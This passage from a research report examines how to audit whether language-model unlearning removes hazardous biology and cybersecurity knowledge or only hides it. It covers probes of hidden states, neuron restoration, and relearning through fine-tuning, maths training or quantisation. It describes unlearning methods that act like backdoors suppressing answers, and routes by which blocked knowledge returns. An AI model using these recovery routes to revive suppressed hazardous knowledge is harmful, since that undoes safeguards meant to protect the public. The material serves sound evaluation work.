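RMU's results on Challenger resemble the first row. In a hazardous subject, the fourth row would be the most dangerous for a developer to miss, because the model would pass an audit with only general questions. In the first two rows, the test can't distinguish a cut link from a blocked output without examining the hidden states. The low scores in the third and fifth rows could also come from refusal, so the controls for refusal and confusion still apply.

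Only large differences are meaningful. With 50 questions in each cell, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The error in a recovered share is larger because the formula divides by the accuracy the model could have lost.

### Stored or worked out again

A model might also score high in the "described, specialised" cell without having the treatment schedule stored anywhere. The description may lead it to what it still knows about mites and brood, and a capable model could then work out the midwinter treatment from that. This is a serious objection for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For such models, *REDaCT* (2026) includes preventing the reasoning from reconstructing the forgotten information in the goal of unlearning.

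The objection applies to facts that a model could work out from other knowledge. Someone who knows the mite's biology can derive the midwinter treatment, but nobody can derive the dose printed on a particular product's label or the number of seconds that Challenger flew. An auditor should therefore sort the specialised questions into derivable and arbitrary ones. If the unlearned model also answers the arbitrary ones correctly more often than a reference model does, it must still store those facts. This is why the Challenger results are hard to explain as reasoning, at least for facts such as the 73-second flight time.

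Testing derivable facts requires a control model that has learned the premises but never the conclusions. Suppose the original model answers 90% of the derivable questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 55%. If a reference model that has learned the same biology and reasons equally well gets 52%, reasoning can account for nearly all of the unlearned model's success. If the reference model gets only 20%, most of that success probably comes from stored answers. An ordinary reference model, trained without any text about varroa, may be a poor control because it would also lack many of the premises. It would then derive too few answers, and the auditor would mistake the difference for stored knowledge.

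It is easier to meet these conditions on a small scale, with invented facts. The auditor trains one copy of a model on the premises and the conclusion, and another on the premises alone, then unlearns the conclusion in the first copy and compares the two. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define how much a training example $z_j$ supports a target:

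$$\Delta_j = M(f) - M(f^{(-j)})$$

Here $f$ is a model fine-tuned on all the examples, $f^{(-j)}$ is one fine-tuned the same way without $z_j$, and $M$ measures how well a model can still produce the target. Comparing the two models identifies premises by their effect, without requiring anyone to write down rules. But it takes a separate fine-tuning run for every example, so the paper's method only approximates this comparison.

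Without a suitable reference, the auditor can check the premises fact by fact. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 derivable questions correctly but knows all the premises for only 40 of them. Even if it reasons perfectly, derivation explains at most 40 correct answers, and the other 30 must come from another source, such as storage, guessing or a route the auditor missed. The auditor can also compare answers given immediately with answers given after written reasoning. A large improvement suggests derivation, but this is weaker evidence, because writing about a subject may also help a model recall a stored fact.

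*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a scientific result from a model, together with its paraphrases, the intermediate results that imply it and the multi-step inferences that lead to it, and then testing whether the model can rediscover it. Success would count as evidence of real scientific ability only if the removal had worked, because otherwise the model might be recalling the result.

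The developer needs to know whether the model has stored the treatment date or derives it, because the remedies differ, even though someone who wants the date can get it either way. More thorough unlearning of the schedule could remove a stored date, but to stop a derivation the developer has to remove a premise, such as the fact that a colony in midwinter has no brood. Beekeepers need that fact for other reasons, so it belongs in the retain set.

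## Looking for the knowledge inside the model

If a model describes the varroa treatment only when the prompt doesn't name the mite, its answers can't show whether the name fails to retrieve the facts or the model retrieves them and then blocks them. An auditor who has the weights can examine the hidden states while the model processes the prompt, and test whether they still encode the answer. If they do, the auditor also has to test whether the model uses it, because hidden states can encode information that no later layer uses.

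### How to train a probe, and what to compare it with

Suppose the auditor of the hypothetical beekeeping model writes 400 statements about varroa and its treatment, half of them true. The auditor runs each one through the unlearned model without changing any weights and records the hidden state $h$ of the last token at, say, layer 16. A linear probe, the simplest kind, then estimates the probability that the statement is true as

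$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the list of numbers $w$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. The auditor trains on 300 statements and tests on the other 100. The auditor repeats this at every layer because an answer may form in the middle of the network and disappear before the end.

Suppose the probe sorts 80 of the 100 test statements correctly. Some of that accuracy may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from what the model knows. In Llama 3.1 8B, $h$ consists of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can nearly always fit 300 training labels perfectly, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training statements is therefore no evidence of what the model knows. To check the test accuracy, the auditor can run a random-label control, which labels each fact true or false at random, gives every wording of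 that fact the same label, and trains a second probe on these labels. The labels are unrelated to the truth, so if the second probe clearly beats 50% on the test statements, it is recognising facts that were also in its training statements.

A probe can learn a fact from the auditor's training data rather than find it in the model. This usually happens because the auditor split the data by sentence, so the same fact can appear in both the training and test sets. For example, "the second treatment comes in midwinter" might be in the training set and "treat again in midwinter" in the test set. The auditor can prevent this by splitting the data by fact, so that no test fact appears in training in any wording.

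Even a careful split leaves cues in the wording of the statements. Invented false statements tend to be slightly odd, and any competent language model represents odd sentences differently from natural ones. The auditor should therefore train the same kind of probe on a reference model that never read about varroa. In the constructed case, the reference model might score 62% and the original model 90%. With the unlearned model at 80%, the recovered share is then (80 − 62)/(90 − 62), or 64%, rather than 80%.

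A probe's failure to find the knowledge is harder to interpret. A linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the hidden state reveals, so it misses an answer encoded in a more complicated way. Larger probes find more, but they can also learn more of the answers from their own training instead of reading them from the model, which makes the controls more important.

### Why a silent output proves so little

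Deeb and Roger's definition of removal used a question with an unguessable answer, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The same set-up gives an exact relation between what the weights, the hidden states and the output contain. Let $Y$ be the answer and $\hat{\theta}$ the weights after unlearning. Fix a question that doesn't give the answer away, and let $R$ be the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer and $Z$ the model's output. The weights determine the hidden states, and the hidden states determine the output, apart from the random choice of tokens. Each step can lose information about $Y$, but none can create any, so

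$$I(Z;Y) \le I(R;Y) \le I(\hat{\theta};Y)$$

where $I$ is again mutual information. Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality.

If the output reveals the answer, the hidden states and the weights must both contain it. They may still contain all of it when the output doesn't reveal it. If the link between the weights and the hidden states has been cut, the weights may also store an answer that leaves no trace in the hidden states. Deletion requires that the weights contain no information about the answer, and no probe measures that directly.

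Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it*, examine how large the gap between output and hidden states can get. (Wei, Niu and colleagues' study of inferring real facts opens its title with the same question, but it is a different paper.) The last step of a language model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix $W$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If moving the hidden state in some direction $v$ raises every score equally, the output doesn't change at all. The paper measures how nearly a direction has this property with

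$$\Delta(v) = \min_{\lambda}\, \max_i \left| (Wv)_i - \lambda \right|$$

where $(Wv)_i$ is what a step along $v$ adds to the score of token $i$, and $\lambda$ is any constant.

Suppose the model encodes the answer in the hidden state's position along $v$. Under the theorem's assumptions, the information that reaches the output is at most $\Delta(v)^2$ times the variance of that position between answers. The information in the hidden state doesn't depend on $W$, so a developer could change $W$ to make the output as uninformative as they liked without removing any information from the hidden state.

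The theorem shows that such a model is possible, but doesn't show that unlearning produces one. Its two bounds also describe slightly different things, because the bound on the output holds the prompt fixed and the bound on the hidden state doesn't. When prompts vary, a hidden state that records only the question is informative about the answer to anyone with an answer key, but so is the question itself before any model reads it. A probe with enough capacity and training examples could learn part of the answer key, which is the main worry about the experiments in the same paper.

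### Reading answers out of hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues used a probe that writes text. At each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new output matrix, starting from the model's own, to turn hidden states into the words of the right answer. They trained on 80% of the forget set's questions and tested on the other 20%. The table lists the models and methods. Gradient Difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU appeared earlier in this report, and SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist further training.

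| Forget set | Model | Unlearning methods | What the probes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 invented authors | Llama 3.2 1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | More right answers than the output gave, for almost every method |
| MUSE, BBC news articles | Llama 2 7B | Gradient Difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Much of the articles' wording at many layers, and more facts than the output gave in the last layers |
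| WMDP biology, rewritten as open questions | Zephyr-7B | Gradient Difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Hazardous content even where the output scored almost nothing |

One of the news questions is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 produced 2005. The model answered 2000 after SimNPO and 2001 after SAM, but probes at the same layer again produced 2005.

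This looks like a clear case of blocked output, in which the right year forms and the last three layers then replace it. But a model that had never seen the BBC article might well place the party in 2005 too, because John and Furnish entered a widely reported civil partnership that December. Probing such a reference model would show whether it does. Reisizadeh and colleagues mainly compare each probe with the same model's output, which can't show whether the model learned a fact from the forget set or could have given it anyway.

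The size of the probes makes that comparison more important. The paper calls its probes "lightweight", but an output matrix for Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights. In the biology test, such a probe trains on roughly a thousand right answers about hazardous biology. A second language model grades its replies from 1 to 4, giving credit for partial knowledge, so a probe that had only learned to write plausible biology might earn some credit. The researchers held out a fifth of the questions, which rules out plain memorisation of answers, but questions about the same invented author or the same pathogen overlap.

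Some of the knowledge also still showed in the models' outputs. On factual questions about the news, the original Llama 2 scored 63.7, and the five unlearned models scored between 38.7 and 53.4. On reproducing the articles' wording, the original scored 56.3, while NPO, SURE and SAM scored 0.3 or less. This second measure counts words in common with the real article. A model that had never seen the article would normally share some words with it just by writing ordinary news prose, so a score near zero suggests that training pushed the output away from the text, which points to suppression even without a probe.

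The biology results also bear on the linear probes that Li and colleagues used to defend RMU. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared, 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but the text-writing probes recovered more after RMU than after either of the others. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in task. A model can fail at multiple choice just by scrambling the ranking of a few tokens at one position, while the rest of the hidden state stays readable. However much the probes' own learning contributed, the reversal shows that failing to find knowledge with one kind of probe doesn't rule out finding it with another.

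### Membership is not knowledge

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained linear probes at each layer of unlearned Llama models to classify whether a text belongs to the forget set. On TOFU and MUSE, they report that the probes could still pick out the forget set after every major unlearning method they tried.

A probe's error rate gives a minimum for the information in the hidden states. If $M$ is membership (yes or no) and the probe errs with probability $e$, Fano's inequality gives

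$$I(R;M) \ge H(M) - H_b(e)$$

where $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about membership before looking and $H_b(e)$ is the uncertainty of a coin that comes up heads with probability $e$. With equal numbers of members and non-members, $H(M)$ is 1 bit. A probe that errs 10% of the time then proves at least 0.53 bits. (Goel and colleagues print a looser form, which is empty for a yes-or-no label because its lower limit on the error never rises above zero.)

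Goel and colleagues then ask how much of this information the unlearned model shares with the original. They use partial information decomposition, which splits the information two sources carry about a target into a part found in both, a part unique to each, and a part available only from the two together. They call the shared part residual knowledge and the part found only in the original model unlearned knowledge. In a hypothetical example, the original model's hidden states carry 0.9 bits about membership, the unlearned model's carry 0.6, and the two share 0.5. Residual knowledge is then 0.5 bits, unlearned knowledge is 0.4, and 0.1 bits are unique to the unlearned model.

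To estimate the shared part, the researchers train one linear probe on the final hidden layer of each model and require the two probes to make the same predictions. The probes' performance under this constraint gives a lower bound on the shared information. Goel and colleagues report that models with more residual knowledge are more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct forgotten data, and they suggest using a related score to decide when a model should decline to answer.

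The problem with this method is its choice of target. A model that had never read about varroa could still tell texts about varroa from texts about swarming, because the words are different. The original model could too, so the two would share plenty of information about which topic a text belongs to, and the method would report residual knowledge in a model that had nothing to forget. Goel and colleagues propose that residual knowledge close to zero might certify unlearning, but a perfectly retrained model could fail this test. The score's correlation with reconstruction attacks suggests that it measures something real, but it would be better evidence about knowledge if the target were the answer to an unguessable question, which the mathematics also allows.

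Separation between groups of hidden states can also be mistaken for evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. After unlearning, a two-dimensional plot of hidden states might show the forget-set texts in a tight cluster, far from the retain-set texts and from where they used to be. Goel and colleagues' measure would count this separation as information about the forget set that the model still carries.

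If a model's hidden states for the texts it was trained to forget form a separate cluster, the model processes those texts differently, but this doesn't show whether the knowledge was deleted or blocked. RMU produces such a cluster because it trains the model to move its hidden states for all these texts towards one distant point. Yet in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, blocking two directions in the hidden states restored most of the lost biology accuracy. To support a claim of removal, an auditor would need to know whether differences within the cluster, such as those between true and false statements, still predict the answers better than they do in a reference model.

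### Concepts written in the weights

Even when a probe passes all its controls, the model may not use the information the probe found. To find out, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change. The ConceptVectors benchmark, from a 2024 study led by Yihuai Hong, does this by changing the weights. The ten concepts in Hong and colleagues' component swaps came from this benchmark.

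Multiplying an MLP neuron's value vector by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top-scoring tokens show which words the neuron promotes. For most neurons, these tokens are unrelated, but for some, nearly all belong to one subject, such as the characters and places of the Harry Potter books. The researchers used a language model to pick out vectors with a clear subject, then checked them by hand, which left 285 concepts across Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. To validate a vector, they added random noise to it and questioned the model it came from. Answers about the vector's concept got much worse, while answers about other concepts changed little.

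The existing unlearning methods in the study barely altered these vectors, even when the models' answers changed a lot. They mostly reduced how much the vectors contributed while the model was running, which agrees with the later finding from the component swaps. Directly damaging the vectors removed the model's ability to answer questions about the concept. It also made the knowledge less likely to resurface under jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's restraints.

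An unchanged vector is a clear sign that a method left at least one trace of the concept in place, but it's an incomplete measure of knowledge. A list of words associated with Harry Potter isn't a fact about him, and if most facts have backup paths, as Hochman and colleagues found, no single vector holds all of them. The benchmark also covers only concepts whose vectors are easy to recognise, so an auditor may find no varroa vector to inspect.

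Like RMU, the ablation may hide facts that the model still stores. A neuron for Harry Potter fires on text about Harry Potter, so replacing its vector with noise gives the model noise whenever the subject comes up. Worse answers after the ablation show that the model relies on the vector or is sensitive to noise at that point, but they don't prove that the facts were stored there and are now gone.

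### Which neurons unlearning changes

The most detailed internal study of unlearned models so far is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program. They study individual MLP neurons, which, unlike a probe, require no additional training. They can compare when a neuron fires and what it writes to the residual stream in the original model and after further training. They first tried this on models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours, then on public models trained to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

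Of these 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer's text first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. According to Infobae, letter-choice accuracy had fallen towards chance while general performance held up, so the unlearning had passed the usual checks.

That count is suggestive, but it includes only questions the original model got right, and a model without the knowledge could also get most of those right. Suppose the original model answers 1,000 of 2,000 questions correctly, and on 400 of those the right answer is the most natural sentence. A model with none of the knowledge would still rank those 400 correctly, and guessing on the other 600 would get it about 150 more. That makes 550 out of 1,000, or most of them. Real benchmarks may have far fewer such giveaways, but the count can't rule them out without a reference model, so the interventions on neurons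 are better evidence.

Shone and Dunlap propose two mechanisms. The methods that score best on the standard test seem to work like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input triggers. Infobae reports that, after unlearning, some neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but stay weak on other text. Their output adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. The earlier analysis of RMU found something similar but did not identify the neurons that respond to the subject.

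The other mechanism appeared in models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. These models seem to work out the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end, which this report calls a blocked output. A Chinese account of the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that neurons that had always been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and up to hundreds of times more active with TAR. Infobae adds that the damage extends to text outside cybersecurity, which probably helps explain why methods of this kind tend to harm general abilities.

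Probe results should differ between the two mechanisms. If an answer forms in the middle layers and disappears later, a probe between those points should find it, as Reisizadeh and colleagues' probes seemed to do after NPO and SimNPO. If noise interrupts the calculation early, the answer may never form, and a probe could fail at every layer, as linear probes did after RMU. An auditor who relied only on probes would then judge the model with the backdoor more favorably.

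To test whether the altered neurons caused the low scores, Shone and Dunlap restored a small group of them to their state before unlearning. In some of the models, lost answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. 新智元 puts the size of the first group at a few dozen out of about 460,000 neurons.

Any step back towards the original model might help a little, but the random control shows that these particular neurons make the difference. It can't by itself show that the answers were stored elsewhere all along, since the restored neurons came from the original model, which could answer the questions. Hong and colleagues' component swaps had the same weakness, and there it was serious because they restored several whole layers' worth of signals. A few dozen neurons are much less likely to contain the answers to questions from all over cybersecurity, so unlearning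 had probably changed them in a way that blocked access to knowledge stored in the rest of the network.

Another experiment avoids the weakness. In models unlearned with the methods K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shift the hidden states in one common direction. When researchers removed only that direction, the share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first rose from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%, according to 新智元. As with the two "junk" directions in RMU, the answers can't have come from the direction itself, so the unlearned models must still have had what they needed to rank them correctly.

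Given these figures, the count of 14 may include models that passed partly because of giveaways and leave out models whose knowledge was merely better hidden. If the shares refer to the questions that the original model got right, the K-FADE and CUT models started below half and were among the nine not counted, even though they still held much of the knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The restorations worked in some of the models, so the evidence is stronger for those than for the whole group. They studied public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. They also did not test whether a model could help anyone carry out an attack, and ranking the right answer first doesn't show that it could.

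The researchers also suggest why hiding knowledge might score better than deleting it. Developers train these methods on a limited collection of cybersecurity texts, then test them on questions about the subject in general. A method that deleted only what those texts contain would leave the model's other cybersecurity knowledge intact, so the model could still answer many of the questions. A backdoor triggered by anything that resembles cybersecurity would lower the score across the whole test. If this is right, backdoors would score better on the benchmark than deletion. Infobae reports that the researchers doubt whether a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that wasn't in the material chosen for removal.

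### Comparing features with a retrained model

All of these studies look for the original model's knowledge in the unlearned one. A complete comparison would also include a model retrained without the forget set, because a retrained model can differ from the original in more than the missing knowledge. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, make this comparison for image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain many times.

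They begin with two models that give identical outputs. Each turns an input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$ and then applies a final layer to get a prediction. Suppose somebody makes one small update to the final layer, using a single training example $x_i$. The prediction for any other input $x_j$ changes by

$$-\eta\,\left(\phi(x_j)\cdot\phi(x_i)\right) g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the direction that would increase the error on $x_i$. The vector $g_i$ is the same in both models, since their outputs agree. But if the two models consider different pairs of inputs similar, the product $\phi(x_j)\cdot\phi(x_i)$ differs, and the predictions come apart after one step. Matching outputs on the day of the audit therefore doesn't guarantee matching behaviour after any later training.

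Dolgova and colleagues also prove that retraining can require features the original model never had. In their constructed data, a simple shortcut predicts the label everywhere. A second, more complicated pattern predicts the correct label in the retain set and the opposite label in the forget set, and they scale it so that the two effects cancel. A model trained on both sets learns only the shortcut. Removing the forget set, however small it is, makes the second pattern useful, and a retrained model comes to rely on it almost entirely.

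Unlearning by training on random labels doesn't make this switch. When the forget set is 1% of the data, it leaves the shortcut 49.5 times as strong as the second pattern, whereas in the retrained model that ratio falls to zero. Gradient ascent eventually makes the switch but can take nearly as long as retraining. The example is artificial, and in a language model few facts about a mite could have been cancelling out a rival pattern. Still, it shows that subtracting something from the original model isn't always enough to produce the model that would have existed without the data.

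They trained ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, on the 100 kinds of object in the CIFAR-100 dataset, then removed 20 of the kinds. They trained 20 copies under each condition because features vary from one training run to the next. To define a feature, they ran the same images through all the copies, extracted the main patterns of response, and grouped the patterns that recurred. They could then measure separately which of the retrained models' features an unlearned model lacked and which extra features it had.

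None of the eight unlearning methods closely reproduced the features of the retrained models, though most did well on standard tests. Some unlearned models stayed close to the original, while others moved far from it without getting nearer to the retrained ones. The table shows how much of the retrained models' features was missing when several of the models were given pictures of flowers, and how well each recognised the flowers after the experimenters trained a new final layer.

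| Model | Missing features | Flower accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the forget set affected the weights and tries to reverse the effect, changed the model's features very little. It looks the best of the eight, but its figures are almost the same as the original model's. An auditor who checked only for missing features would conclude that it had done no damage and overlook what it had kept. When the experimenters gave each model a new final layer trained partly on forgotten images, influence unlearning and the original again grouped together, away from the other methods.

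Dolgova and colleagues also tried to correct the mismatch for one method, SalUn, by adding features that retraining would have produced and removing features that it wouldn't have. The model's later behaviour moved towards the retrained model's, and it moved further than when they added random features. The features they identified therefore account for at least part of the difference between the two models.

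In an audit of forgotten knowledge, the extra features matter most because the forgotten material could survive in them. Missing features point to collateral damage. This evidence comes from image classifiers that forgot whole categories, and specialised facts in a language model may behave differently. Repeating the comparison on language models would require retraining sets of them from scratch, which is practical only for small models.

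## Testing whether further training brings the knowledge back

A probe detects only what reaches the hidden states, so it may miss facts that the weights still store. An auditor with the weights can look for those facts by training the model a little further, which should bring the answers back if they were only suppressed. But this training can also teach the model facts it had lost. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger train a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then question it about others.

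### Splitting the forgotten facts

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical beekeeping model wanted it to forget the publication years of 500 varroa studies. After unlearning, the auditor trains the model on 400 of these facts, chosen at random, then tests it on the other 100.

If training a model on the publication dates of 400 studies raises its accuracy on the other 100 from 27% to 65%, the weights must have held those answers all along, because the 400 dates don't reveal the other 100. Training on one group can bring back the other because the same unlearning covered both. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests that current methods add a single inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks answers in certain contexts. Training on a few of the facts would remove the inhibitor and make the rest available too.

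The test requires the two groups to be independent. The years in which the mite reached each country would be a bad choice because the mite spreads between neighbours, so a model retrained on the year for Belgium could produce a good estimate for the Netherlands.

Deeb and Roger measure how much an unlearning method $U$ leaves behind as

$$\max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\left[\text{Acc}_V\left(A_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

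$T$ is the training group, $V$ is the test group and $\theta$ is the original weights. $U_{T \cup V}(\theta)$ is the model after unlearning both groups, and $A_T$ is an attack that may use only the facts in $T$. $\text{Acc}_V$ is accuracy on $V$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over different ways of splitting the facts. The formula takes the best of all possible attacks, but an auditor can only try a few. A successful attack therefore shows that the model kept at least as much knowledge as the attack recovered, but if an attack fails, another might still succeed.

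### What Deeb and Roger found

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts.

| Dataset | Facts | Learned in | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | When major events of the twentieth century happened | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| MMLU | General knowledge, in subject groups with little in common | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | At least 88% |
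| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | Below 35% for two methods, high for RMU |

The WMDP set is small because Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from the original 3,260 in those two subjects, since one question can reveal the answer to a similar one. They filtered so strictly that they also removed many questions that probably wouldn't have affected the test.

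The researchers tested three unlearning methods: Gradient Difference, RMU, and training on sentences that state wrong answers. They tuned each so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and the final test, because a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format. For each dataset, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157, then repeated this with a different test group. With so few questions, sampling error alone could move an average by up to about 5.5 percentage points.

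The 88% is the model's accuracy after further training divided by the original model's accuracy, so it is somewhat higher than the share of lost accuracy that was recovered. It is also the lowest figure for any combination of method and pretraining dataset, so recovery was typically larger.

Deeb and Roger also repeated the unlearning at greater strengths, to test whether the methods had been too gentle because they also had to protect the model's other knowledge. On the Years questions, they applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

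They also tried to build a model that would defeat the test by hiding each fact separately. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they trained only the second half to make the model forget some of those birthdays and remember others. The forgotten birthdays had to still be there, because the layers that learned them hadn't changed. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test also succeeded against RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to fine-tune on harmful material, although this took a longer search for good training settings.

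### Facts from fine-tuning

The results for the birthdays differ from those for the other facts in the table. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all of the birthdays, recovery below 35% means accuracy below 35%, which is close to the 31.2% reached by a model with no knowledge of them. Gradient Difference and training on wrong answers therefore seem to have deleted most of these facts, although the same methods only hid facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They recommend testing unlearning on facts from pretraining, because facts learned in fine-tuning can make a method look more robust than it is.

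The result comes from one dataset and was sensitive to a small flaw in it. In an earlier version of the paper, a few of the invented people shared a name but had different birthdays, and retraining did recover the forgotten facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

Later work on models that handle both images and text suggests the same. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares how models unlearn real faces and landmarks with how they unlearn invented people and landmarks added by fine-tuning. Accuracy on the invented material collapsed much faster. The paper's explanation is that invented facts are relatively isolated, while facts from pretraining are tied to other useful knowledge. But the comparison measures how quickly a model stops answering correctly, so it can't show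 whether the invented facts were gone or only easier to suppress.

This affects much of the evidence on unlearning. *PULSE* (2025) points out that the benchmarks TOFU and MUSE test only knowledge that experimenters added by fine-tuning. Models learn hazardous knowledge during pretraining, so a method that appears to delete facts about TOFU's fictional authors may well only block access to hazardous knowledge of biology.

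### Controls for retraining tests

A gain after retraining has at least three possible sources: knowledge left in the weights, the training data, and practice with the questions. Running the same training on other models or using different data helps tell them apart.

**A reference model given the same training** shows how much a model improves when it has no knowledge to recover. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on TOFU. They trained unlearned models to answer questions about some of the forgotten authors, then tested them on the others. They did the same with a reference model that had never seen any of those authors. An answer counts as revived if its overlap with the true answer rises from below half the original model's score to at least half. Subtracting the reference model's revival rate from an unlearned model's rate removes the gains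 that come from the training itself.

They used this test to check an internal measure called J-Access. The measure uses questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the answer, and considers only cases where the model's output doesn't reveal the name. It estimates which words the hidden states in the middle and late layers are leading towards, and counts how often the author's name is among the top ten. The score is 0 for the reference model and 1 for the original, and the median of 398 public unlearned models was 0.69.

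Models with higher J-Access scores needed fewer training steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70) and revived more answers (0.35). The second correlation fell to 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, the ones an auditor would most want to tell apart. J-Access also failed to predict which individual facts would return. Song and colleagues suggest this is because retraining reopens a pathway that all the facts share, much as the inhibitor theory would predict. When they trained models to lower their J-Access scores, the scores fell from 0.67 to 0.55 but revival rose from 28% to 39%, so the training had apparently only hidden the knowledge from the measure.

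A reference model is useful only if it differs from the unlearned model solely in the forgotten material. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) adds invented facts to small and medium-sized models, then builds the reference by rerunning exactly the same training without the facts to be forgotten. It repeats this to measure how much one reference differs from another. This method is practical when the facts come from a short round of fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, it would mean training the whole model again, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes as computationally infeasible for modern language models.

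The auditor therefore has to choose between fine-tuned facts, which come with a proper reference model but may be unusually easy to delete, and facts from pretraining, which are the ones that matter in practice but rarely have a reference model. Deeb and Roger could check experimentally that the random birthdays were independent, but for the Years questions they had to rely on the argument that one date doesn't reveal another.

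**Unrelated training data** provides an easier control to run. If a model recovers biology knowledge after training on mathematics, that knowledge can't have come from the new training data. In informal experiments from 2026, the experimenter trained six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. These were the same versions used in the attempt to switch off refusal. The experimenter measured their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU before and after the training. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

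| Unlearning method | Biology before (%) | Biology after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

After RMU, training on school maths recovered 92% of the lost biology accuracy. General knowledge fell slightly over the same training, so the model hadn't just become better at multiple-choice tests. Biology accuracy recovered similarly after Gradient Difference, but that model's MMLU score also more than doubled, because unlearning had badly damaged the whole model and the maths training repaired it. Some of its biology knowledge probably survived unlearning, since the repaired model could answer questions that no maths problem covers, but the result doesn't show that unlearning had suppressed biology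 in particular.

The remaining possibility is that the training raises scores even when there is no knowledge to restore. To check this, the experimenter compared each run with **matched maths training on the original Llama**. Deeb and Roger use the same control when they divide by the original model's accuracy after retraining.

Even with these controls, a benchmark score can overstate how much knowledge has returned. In a different intervention, the experimenter removed a direction from the hidden states of the two RMU models, then read the explanations they wrote when an answer changed. Only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the right answer, and a smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern. Some of the mismatch came from general incoherence, because the models' output was also self-contradictory on questions they had answered correctly throughout.

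The maths result also matters in practice, because a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for its own purposes could restore hazardous knowledge without meaning to or noticing. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces ILU, the addition in the table's second row, to prevent this. ILU limited the gain to 24 points, compared with 41 for ordinary RMU, but the model still ended up with much of the biology knowledge.

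### Rounding the weights

An unlearned model can recover knowledge without any training at all. Developers and users often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a different group from the one behind NPO, found that quantisation can undo unlearning. With $N$ bits, it replaces each weight $w$ in a block by

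$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

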